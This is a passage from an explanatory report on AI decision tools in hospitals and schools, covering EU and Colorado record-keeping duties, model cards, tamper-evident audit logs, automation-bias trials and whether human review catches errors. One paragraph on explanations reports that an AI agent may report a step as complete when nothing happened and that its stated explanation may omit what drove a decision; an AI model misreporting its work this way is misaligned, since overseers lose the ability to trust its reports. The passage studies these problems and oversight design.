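For the pupil, the most valuable field is the reason for the decision. The deputy head signs a form about only one boy, so she has time to write down why she expects the lower track to help him and what she looked at besides his name being marked in red.

These records are scattered, and their formats differ. In the boy's case, the education authority holds the scores and the school holds the form. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that every team that deploys an AI agent builds its own format for audit records. They base this on their own reading of existing systems and have left a structured survey for a later paper. If they are right, an inspector comparing two hospitals will first have to work out whether their logs record the same things.

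### How long deployers and developers must keep records

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital may control very few of these logs if the developer runs the software on the developer's own servers, so the hospital should secure a right to copies in its contract.

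The duty also covers only logs that the system generates, which excludes the committee's minutes about the threshold and the deputy head's form. Under Article 26(6), other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, can set a different retention period. Because the logs contain sensitive information about patients and pupils, a cautious data-protection officer may want to delete them as soon as the law allows.

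Suppose the boy's school starts using a new dropout system in January 2028, and the deputy head signs his move on 6 March. If the system counts as a high-risk placement tool, the school may delete the log of his score after six months, from 6 September. At a parents' evening in November, his mother learns that the lower track doesn't lead to the examinations he needs, and she appeals. If the school has deleted the log, it still has the signed form, but nobody can establish how the software arrived at 0.71, and the school would struggle to give her the explanation that Article 86 requires.

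The patient could have the same problem. If the hospital's software is a new medical device covered by the Act and she falls ill on 14 January 2029, the log can be gone by mid-July. After two weeks in intensive care and months of recovery, she may not have spoken to a lawyer by then.

Both could argue that six months was never "appropriate" for their system. The boy's argument is strong, because a placement affects a pupil for years, but no court can rule on it before the duties begin. Article 26 does not expressly require a deployer to stop deleting logs when someone complains. It does require a deployer to report serious incidents immediately and cooperate with the authorities, and a sensible hospital would preserve its logs at that point. But the hospital must first recognise that an incident occurred, and a missing alert is easy to overlook.

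From January 2027, Colorado will require deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for longer, at least three years after the decision. A Colorado school that moved the boy in March 2028 would have to keep those records until at least March 2031, when he would be about 16.

The statute is vague about these records. They "may include" version identifiers, lists of changes and documentation of steps taken to reduce risks, but the statute doesn't mention the input or the score. Yet Colorado's right to human review requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence, and a school would find it hard to show that this happened without some record of what the reviewer looked at.

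Developers in Colorado must also keep version identifiers, lists of changes and update notices for three years, but the three years start when they create the record. Suppose a developer documents version 5 in February 2027 and a school uses that version to place a pupil in January 2030. The developer may discard its documentation in February 2030, while the school has to keep its own records until January 2033. The school should therefore save a copy of the developer's documentation when it installs each version.

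The law's exemptions for health care also cover record-keeping, so the three-year rule would not apply to the case of the woman with sepsis. Schools get less relief, because those covered by FERPA, the student-records law, can use a shortcut for notices and corrections but not for record-keeping.

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period | Invented case it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs that a high-risk system generates, EU | The deployer, where it controls them | Six months | Both, if the systems are new and high-risk |
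| Records that show compliance, Colorado | The deployer | Three years from the decision | The pupil |
| Versions, changes and update notices, Colorado | The developer | Three years from the record's creation | The pupil |

Both laws allow longer retention periods set elsewhere. A hospital may well keep a patient's chart longer than its software logs, and an investigator who arrives after the logs are deleted may find only the nurse's note.

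### What American health-record software had to disclose

Some of the investigator's questions are about the tool in general, such as whose records the developer trained it on. American hospitals have had a way to answer such questions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record software, and hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to some Medicare payments.

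A rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified software to supply information about their predictive tools by the end of 2024. Officials compare this information to a "model card", a short description of a model and its limits. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the main contents:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its release date and any revision dates
- its output, its intended use and the uses it was not meant for
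- the data used to train and test it
- whether it uses demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments

Users had to be able to read this in plain language, on the screen itself or through a link. However, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. On that wording, it would not cover a tool a hospital had built for itself.

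A model card for the deterioration score could have shown the investigator that the developer used records from three large city hospitals. The hospital could also have read this warning before anyone fell ill. The card would not have shown what the software did at four in the morning, because a model card describes the tool and contains nothing about individual patients.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop these requirements completely. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep them, along with 13 privacy and security criteria that ONC also wanted to remove, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The final rule, HTI-5, keeps the privacy and security criteria and removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*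 (2026) reports that the rule ends every requirement to supply this information, as well as developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

ONC argues that well-established functions will survive without a certification requirement. It cites surveys showing that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified record system in 2024, and it used this reasoning to drop criteria for functions such as family health history. The argument applies poorly to model cards, because developers have had to supply them only since the end of 2024, which is hardly long enough for them to become standard practice.

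Hospitals that want this information will now have to negotiate for it. ONC doesn't expect them to save money in return, since it assumes developers will invest their savings instead of cutting prices. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers that contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws may still impose duties on them. Hospitals would also be wise to keep the model cards they already have, because someone may investigate a 2025 or 2026 decision years later.

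### What families can inspect and correct

In the United States, a parent, guardian or eligible student can use FERPA procedures to inspect some school records and ask the school to amend them. Colorado's statute relies on these procedures.

Inspecting the boy's file helps his parents only if it contains his score. A red name on a counsellor's list may disappear when the list updates, and the parents would then find little besides the signed form. In Colorado they could also ask for the software's version number, but the school has to provide it only if the developer has supplied it.

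Correcting a record can make a decision harder to reconstruct. Suppose the parents show in May that the school wrongly recorded two weeks of absence, and the school fixes the file. Anyone who recalculates the March score from the corrected file may get 0.62 instead of 0.71 and wrongly conclude that the software malfunctioned, when it worked as designed on wrong data. The person to ask about the error is whoever recorded the absences. The school should correct the current file but also keep the frozen copy of the data the software used, with a note that it contains an error.

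### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. The deployer usually holds it and may be the one under investigation. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that makes changes to the log detectable. ClinGuard is a layer of software that checks what an AI agent proposes to do, such as sending a referral to a nursing home, before the agent does it.

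For each proposal, ClinGuard produces a decision record containing the evidence used, the policies that applied, the alternatives considered, the checker's verdict and the people who confirmed it. ClinGuard also notes which versions of its policies and the checking software were in use. A separate ledger holds a short entry for each record, protected by hashes. A hash is a string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one digit of the file produces a different string.

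Each ledger entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a hospital used this kind of ledger for its deterioration scores, and someone later changed 52 to 42 in the four o'clock entry, that entry would no longer match the hash stored in the five o'clock entry. To hide the change, that person would have to recompute the hash stored in every later entry. Each entry also carries a digital signature from the component that wrote it.

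An administrator with enough access could still replace the whole chain or delete its most recent entries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and require the hospital to regularly publish the latest hash to an outside witness. If a regulator holds the hash from Monday night, nobody can rewrite Monday's entries on Friday without being found out. They also require storage that can't be overwritten and a read-only copy for the institution's own overseers.

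These measures protect an entry only after the system has written it, so they don't correct a blood pressure reading that was wrong when recorded. If the hospital deletes the input after six months but keeps the hash, the investigator can use the hash to check a copy found elsewhere, but she can't recover the input from it.

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on synthetic patients and on past records from a real hospital, but have not used it in live care. They planted five kinds of fault in the agent's proposals, such as an invented policy or out-of-date patient information. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% of 500 in the real records. Because the planted faults were all in the proposals, these rates don't measure how well the ledger exposes tampering. Wu and colleagues report that checking a ledger chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a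 second and turned up no errors. That speed is encouraging, since 100,000 entries is roughly four days of scores at the invented hospital. Three of the researchers are inventors on a pending patent for the underlying methods, so an independent test would be welcome.

ClinGuard in its current form would not have helped the woman with sepsis, because it records only proposed actions. Her score stayed below the threshold, so nobody proposed an action and the ledger would have had no entry.

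### Rerunning a decision

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Decision2Care, that records the options it rejected as well as the one it chose. The system answers an average of 233 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions per emergency case. For each question, the model gives a probability for every option, and a separate program applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The log contains the question, the patient information available at that point, all the probabilities and the rule. A test with a probability of 0.45 therefore appears in the log although nobody ordered it, whereas a log of alerts would omit it.

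A reviewer can ask the model any question again using the information recorded at the time. The reviewer can also remove a result and rerun the case to see whether the diagnosis changes. One patient had upper abdominal pain shortly after her gallbladder was removed. From her history alone, the system still gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89. It put the probability of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can therefore see in the log both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

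Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on 546 past admissions covering 12 diseases. When they left out two enzyme results, accuracy for pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while leaving out the imaging or the routine blood tests made no difference. They also traced each of the system's four high-confidence errors to a single imaging report.

Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of the cases correctly. A more conventional agent that reasons in text scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on its language model. Two of its three versions were significantly more accurate than Decision2Care. A hospital might therefore have to give up some accuracy to be able to reconstruct decisions, at least with current systems.

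Rerunning a case also doesn't always give the same answer. Across five runs on 15 patients with pulmonary embolism, Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 13 in its worst run and 14 in its best, so at least one patient's diagnosis changed. One version of the text-based agent correctly diagnosed 9 in its worst run and 12 in its best, so at least three patients' diagnoses changed. A hospital that plans to rerun disputed cases still has to keep the original output, because a new run may not reproduce the error.

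### The missed alert, reconstructed

If the invented hospital had kept the full minimum record and could rerun its model, the investigator would have the information in both columns of the following table. If the hospital had deleted its logs, she would have only the information in the second column.

| Time | Full record | Chart note |
|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | Score 31 | Nothing |
| 02:00 | Score 44, with pulse and breathing rate rising | Nothing |
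| 04:00 | Score 52 against a threshold of 60, so no flag; the laboratory values date from the previous afternoon | Nothing |
| 04:10 | The nurse opens the alerts-only list and does not open the trend | "Drowsy. No alert. Continue observations." |
| 04:12 | The nurse opens the next patient's page | Nothing |
| 07:40 | A doctor diagnoses sepsis | Sepsis diagnosed |

If the investigator has only the chart note, she learns that the patient was drowsy and that the nurse noticed but did not call a doctor. "No alert" could mean that the score was low, that it was just under the threshold, or that the software had lost its connection to the laboratory. She cannot tell which, and the nurse is the only person she has reason to question.

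The full record lets her find out why the software didn't flag the patient. The version number matches the one the hospital bought, which rules out a faulty update. She reruns the model on the saved input and gets 52 again, so the software did what the hospital had set it to do. When she lowers the threshold from 60 to 50, the software flags the patient at 04:00. She then checks the safety committee's minutes, which show that the committee chose 60 to limit false alarms and knew that the software would miss some patients.

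The laboratory values were twelve hours old, so the developer has to explain how its model treats out-of-date results. The screen settings show that the designers hid the trend, the staff roster shows that managers gave one nurse twelve patients, and the purchase file shows that the board never asked for a test on the hospital's own wards. Routine deletion alone can remove these records and leave only the chart note, which doesn't show what any of these people did.

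The full record supports the nurse in part, but it also shows that the trend was one click away and that she moved on after two minutes without opening it. Lawyers for the nurse and the hospital would no doubt disagree about what that omission proves.

### Clicks, reasons and explanations

An access log shows that someone opened a page, but not that they read it. The nurse could have left the screen open while she helped another patient. A short viewing time doesn't prove carelessness either. The counsellor spent two minutes on the boy's name, but she might have needed no longer if she had known his family for years. Conversations leave no record unless someone writes them down.

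Wu and colleagues note that human review often leaves no structured rationale. A compulsory box for reasons would produce more text, but busy staff can fill it with the same phrase every time. Compliance with Colorado's rule that a reviewer must not default to the software's output is especially hard to prove from a log, because the log records the same click whether or not the reviewer thought carefully before agreeing. A specific reason, such as "Absences in spring coincide with his mother's illness", is better evidence than "reviewed and approved" because it shows that the writer looked beyond the score.

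Explanations written by a model need even more caution. Bao and colleagues point out that a language-model agent's transcript lists its actions, but the explanation in it may leave out the results that determined a decision. For example, an agent might recommend a scan and cite the patient's fever. If an investigator removes the fever from the input and the agent still recommends the scan, something else must have been enough to produce the recommendation. An agent can also report a step as complete when nothing has happened. ClinGuard therefore treats a referral as sent only after the receiving system confirms it.

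Removing inputs one at a time can also mislead an investigator. If fever and a raised pulse would each have led to the scan on its own, removing either one changes nothing, and she could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She would have to remove both together to see their effect, but a patient's record contains too many combinations of inputs to test them all.

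## Does human review catch the system's errors?

Good records can show that a reviewer opened a flag and what she did next, but not whether her review made anyone safer. That depends on which of the system's errors she sees and how well she can tell them from correct outputs. In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong advice, even after training in AI, although some ways of organising the review are more effective than others.

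### What a reviewer can do with 135 flags

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the illness its software looks for. The software flags 40 of these 50 (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%). A doctor reviews all 135 flags well, dismissing 57 of the false ones and only four of the true ones.

| | Ill patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| The software raises a flag | 40 | 95 |
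| The doctor dismisses the flag | 4 | 57 |
| The flag stands after review | 36 | 38 |
| The software never raises a flag | 10 | 855 |

The doctor's review raised the share of correct flags from about 30% to about 49% and cut the number of alarms nurses have to answer from 135 to 74. But the hospital now finds 36 of its 50 ill patients instead of 40. The doctor spared 57 people a false alarm but dismissed four ill patients whom the system had flagged, a ratio of about 14 to one. If missing an ill patient does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, patients would have been better off without her review. That could easily be true of sepsis, though false alarms also take nurses away from people who need them.

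Even a perfect reviewer could catch at most 40 of the 50, because she sees only flagged patients. The other ten are among the 865 who, like the woman with sepsis, had no flag. At five minutes a patient, reviewing the flagged patients takes about 11 hours, and reviewing everyone else would take another 72. A random sample of 100 unflagged patients would contain about one of the ten. Sampling could therefore help the hospital estimate how many patients its software misses, but it would find very few of them.

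The example also assumes that the doctor judges each flag on its merits. Researchers have tested that assumption by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The best-known experiments date from 2023 and tested software that reads medical images, so the technology is already dated. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and were shown a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was wrong, their accuracy dropped sharply at every level of expertise, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Very experienced readers were less affected, averaging 1.2 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 4.0 for inexperienced readers.

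A smaller experiment suggests that some AI errors may not sway experts at all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to such errors, and the mammography results suggest that they aren't.

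Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

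The harm from the bad model was thus about four times the benefit from the good one. On those averages, a clinician who received biased predictions in more than about one case in five would do worse than with no AI. To tell whether its own model makes clinicians better or worse overall, a hospital would need to know how often the model goes wrong in this way, and for which patients.

Language models can write fluent advice on almost any case, and doctors follow their errors too. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.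 For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors who received recommendations that were faulty for three of the six patients scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

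The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the control group rather than from bad advice causing harm. Every participant had received 20 hours of training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps, but it does show that trained participants still made many errors. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which relies on competent and trained overseers.

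### From the test room to the clinic

In these trials, participants who received errors got wrong advice half the time. Real systems should be wrong less often, but that could make each error harder to catch, because a doctor who has agreed with the last 50 recommendations has little reason to doubt the next.

The evidence from actual care is mixed. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a language-model system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations (58%) ended up in the final clinical documentation. A harmful entry doesn't always lead to harmful treatment, but human review is a weak safeguard if it lets through more than half of the harmful recommendations.

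By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

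Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice, like the doctor who dismissed four true flags. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a randomised trial of GPT-4, an older language model. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most demanding aim of oversight is for person and system together to perform better than either does alone. The doctors with access to GPT-4 did not meet that aim, as they scored 16 points lower than the model alone.

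This result does not mean that hospitals should remove the doctor, because the researchers had already written up each case. On a ward, somebody has to find out that the patient is drowsy or has stopped taking her tablets. But the result is a problem for any law that assumes a person can only improve the system's output. As the system becomes more accurate, a given override is more likely to be a mistake.

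### Explanations

Legislators and regulators often hope an explanation will help the reviewer notice errors. The FDA leaves some decision-support software outside device regulation partly because a professional can check the basis of its recommendations. Jabbour and colleagues tested one kind of explanation by showing half of the clinicians in their study a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks which parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

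With the biased model, some heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, compared with 11.3 for those who did not. The 2.3-point difference was well within the range of chance. To spot the error in a heatmap, a clinician had to know that a model shouldn't use bone density to diagnose pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

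Written explanations may do better, depending on their form. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade report on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, says that radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it offered a list of possible diagnoses. This is uncomfortable because a list seems to force the doctor to choose, and the FDA used to require one. A wrong diagnosis may seem more credible alongside several plausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning can also mislead if it omits what determined the answer.

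### Teachers, markers and admissions readers

All of these experiments tested clinicians. Research on teachers, exam markers or admissions readers who see an algorithm's score first is scarce, so schools and universities have adopted human review largely without evidence that it works. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after they could use a chatbot than before. But these students were solving practice cases rather than judging another person's work.

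Some of the medical findings probably apply to schools too. A teacher who sees a chatbot's mark of 14 out of 20 before she reads the essay is in much the same position as a radiologist who sees the AI's rating before she studies the mammogram. The teacher's position may be harder, because a biopsy can eventually show the radiologist that she was wrong, but no comparable test can settle what mark an essay deserved. The deputy head in the invented case will not find out whether she was wrong either, because once she has moved the boy to the lower track, nobody can observe how he would have done in the higher one. If he then loses interest in school, his score of 0.71 will seem to have been right.

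JCQ requires assessors to decide the mark themselves, and an exam board could test fairly cheaply whether they do. It could give 100 teachers the same essays with a chatbot's suggested marks, and secretly raise those marks by three points for half of the teachers. If that half gave higher marks than the rest, the board would know roughly how far its teachers follow the software. JCQ's rule would be much easier to defend with such a result.

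### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without the software, at least well enough to recognise a bad answer. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that this ability can fade. Doctors use colonoscopy to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that after routine use of AI began, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 60 per 1,000 examinations.

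The researchers compared examinations before and after the software arrived, without random assignment, so other changes, such as healthier patients or busier doctors, may have affected the result. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing and says the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. Basing a policy on this one study would be a mistake, but so would ignoring it, because a real loss of skill would weaken review gradually and without anyone noticing.

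In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors detected an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because they found more small growths. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange if the software kept working, but reviewers are there for when it fails. It would be a sensible precaution to have doctors do some examinations without AI and to count what they find, which would also show whether their skill is declining.

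### Green's objection to oversight rules

In a 2022 article, Ben Green argued that people often cannot provide the oversight of government algorithms that policies require of them. He concluded that these policies provide false comfort and can make flawed systems look legitimate.

Suppose a parent at the invented school asks the education authority whether its dropout score has ever been shown to help anyone. The authority replies that a counsellor checks every name, which sounds reassuring and spares it from producing any evidence about the score. But the counsellor has two minutes for each name. If the parent later complains about a particular pupil's case, the authority can blame the counsellor, although she had almost no chance of noticing the error. The rule has then made it easier to adopt a doubtful system and harder to hold anyone but the counsellor to account.

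Green's argument is persuasive against rules that treat the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety, but less persuasive against review itself. In the example with 135 flags, removing the doctor would restore four ill patients to the list but also 57 false alarms, and a school that removed the counsellor would lose the only person likely to telephone the boy's mother. An institution that offers human review as a reason to trust its system should have to show that the review works, just as it should have to show that the system does. Most current and forthcoming rules, including Article 26 of the AI Act, require a competent reviewer but not evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

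### Judging before seeing the output

Green's critics can also point to better designs. In most of the experiments above, reviewers could see the system's answer before settling on their own, but they could instead decide first. Sánchez describes what he calls calibrated reliance, in which doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. He presents this as a conceptual framework and says that nobody has demonstrated its effect on patients. Chen and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 randomised trial as evidence that structured collaboration between doctors and AI can improve diagnosis, whereas access alone does not necessarily do so. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* draws a similar lesson from recent research, though its own simulated consultations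 also showed some sign of overreliance.

People who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's output can still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI that agrees with a doctor can therefore make her more confident in a diagnosis without giving her new evidence for it.

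The arrangement also leaves two entries in the log, one from before the doctor saw the AI's rating and one from after. An investigator who sees "suspicious" at 10:02 and "benign" at 10:04 can ask what changed the doctor's mind. If the log held only the final answer, the investigator couldn't tell that the doctor's judgment had changed.

A teacher who decides on a mark before she opens the chatbot's suggestion saves little time, because she has already done all the reading. The software can improve her marking but can't replace much of it. Williamson's reverse arrangement for exams, in which people mark and AI looks for unexpected patterns, is safer but saves little money for the same reason.

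### Sending the reviewer to the doubtful cases

An institution that can't fully review every output may try to direct reviewers' attention to those most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 doctors trained in AI. As in the trial in Pakistan, the doctors evaluated six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. This time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived each rating from the average judgement of three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher.

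The true effect plausibly lies between 1.4 and 13.9 points, so it could be modest. The doctors received both cues together, so we cannot tell whether the traffic light alone would have worked. The method also fails when all four models make the same mistake, because the light is then green and the doctor has one more reason to accept a wrong answer. A hospital should at least check how often the light is green when the advice is bad.

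Texas uses a version of this approach. Its scoring engine sends student answers to people when it has low confidence in the score, so a wrong score with high confidence can go uncaught there too.

The most impressive evidence for targeted review comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI group required 44.2% fewer readings, about 112 per 100 mammograms instead of 200.

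Sánchez summarises the results for about 106,000 women:

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is the important check, because it should have been higher if the AI group had only found more harmless growths while missing dangerous ones. The rate was no worse than with two radiologists, though the trial can't show that it was better. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer.

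In MASAI, unlike at the hospital with 135 flags, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those the software scored low. The software decided only which mammograms got a second reader. The trial could not measure how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. It did show that radiologists working with the software did at least as well as the arrangement they replaced, which is what a screening programme most needs to know. The result is of little help in judging a hospital deterioration score that does not bring most patients to doctors' attention.

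### Telling the system that it is wrong

A reviewer who catches an error in a single score can override it and move on. But an AI agent that helps manage a patient over several days will make further recommendations after a reviewer corrects it. Chen and colleagues examined these later recommendations in an audit called ClinTraj, which replayed 300 cases step by step, 192 of them real hospital admissions and the rest teaching cases. At each step, the AI systems saw only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and what to do with the patient next.

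A reviewer who signs only the discharge diagnosis would not see the potentially harmful decisions that came before it. In the sample from a Chinese hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced OpenAI model among the systems audited, made such a decision in 35.2% of its successful runs. The most common failure was omitting something urgent, which is particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has nothing on the screen to reject.

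The researchers then took 150 cases and replayed the two steps after the first error the audit had identified, giving the system different kinds of feedback. In a bare rejection, they told the system that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. A structured correction included the problem, the right action and the clinical reason.

| Feedback to the AI system | Original error resolved at the next step | New potentially harmful problem within two steps |
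|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the system's output without giving a reason worked no better than giving no feedback at all. That is a serious problem for any product whose human oversight consists of an "accept" and a "reject" button. Rejections that included reasons worked better, and it didn't matter whether the system received the reasons as a form or as ordinary prose.

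But the corrected systems then made new errors more often. A structured correction resolved about 74 of every 100 errors. In about 40 of those 74 cases, the patient's care returned to a safe course. In 21, a new and potentially harmful problem followed, and in the other 13, the next decision was still not defensible. Few of the corrections were dangerous in themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying corrections after the evidence had changed. A reviewer who corrects a system therefore has to check it again when new results arrive.

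ClinTraj tested how AI systems respond to oversight but did not measure how well people perform it. A language model wrote the corrections, and clinicians rated only 72% of them as fully valid. Human reviewers might write better corrections, or might reject an output without explaining why.

The audit also raises doubt about whether reviewers can catch errors, because clinicians often disagreed about what counted as one. Ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 suspected errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether there was an error at all and 0.16 on whether the decision could cause real harm. The clinicians' ratings confirmed only 84 of the 150 first errors in the feedback experiment, although the advantage of structured corrections held for those 84 as well. Some of what looks like a reviewer's failure to catch an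 error may therefore be a disagreement about medicine. An automated checker does not solve this problem, since the language model used to judge the audit's decisions rated half of them potentially unsafe, roughly twice the share that the clinicians did.

### When review adds protection

A reviewer is most useful when she can bring in evidence that the system lacks. The nurse could see that her patient was drowsy, which the deterioration score did not record. The counsellor could have phoned the boy's home and learned about his mother's illness in one conversation. Neither institution gave its reviewer a way to act on what she knew. A hospital could tell nurses to call a doctor about any newly drowsy patient, whatever the score, and a school could forbid any change of track until someone has spoken to the family. Rules like these also help people the software never flags.

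When a reviewer sees only the information the software used, she needs to form her judgement independently, for example by recording it before she sees the output, as the trainee radiologists did. She also needs enough practice without the software for that judgement to be useful, and enough time to make it. If a careful review takes ten minutes and her manager allows two, the manager has in effect decided that most outputs will go unchallenged.

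When a doctor overrides an agent, she should be able to give her reason in a form that changes what the agent does next, and somebody has to track what happens to the patient afterwards. If each override brings a call from a supervisor, she will soon stop overriding the agent, however good her judgement is.

Even then, the balance depends on local numbers. The doctor with 135 flags may be protecting her patients or harming them, depending on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. She can't tell which without knowing what happened to the 61 people whose flags she dismissed.

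## What must a hospital or school check once a system is in use?

The hospital with 135 flags has to find out what happened to the 61 people whose flags the doctor dismissed, and count the outcomes. American hospitals used a popular sepsis score for about three years before researchers at Michigan published an independent test of it. Wisconsin schools used a dropout score for about ten years before anyone published a large study of its effect on graduation. Both studies found problems that staff were unlikely to notice by looking at one patient or pupil at a time.

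### Errors that appear only in the totals

In the invented hospital, the deterioration software flags 12 of every 20 patients who get worse. Suppose it does only half as well after bowel surgery, so that it flags six of the 20 bowel-surgery patients who deteriorate in a year. A nurse may see one or two of the 14 it misses, and each will look like the kind of miss that the safety committee accepted. An analyst who lists all 20 patients would expect about 12 flags and find six. If the software were working at its usual rate, six or fewer flags would occur by chance in less than one year in 100.

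Performance can also decline over time, which is known as drift. If a hospital starts sending its healthier patients home a day earlier, the patients who remain are sicker than those whose data the developer used to fit the model. The share of correct flags might fall from 24% to 16% within a year. Staff would hardly notice, since most flags were already false alarms.

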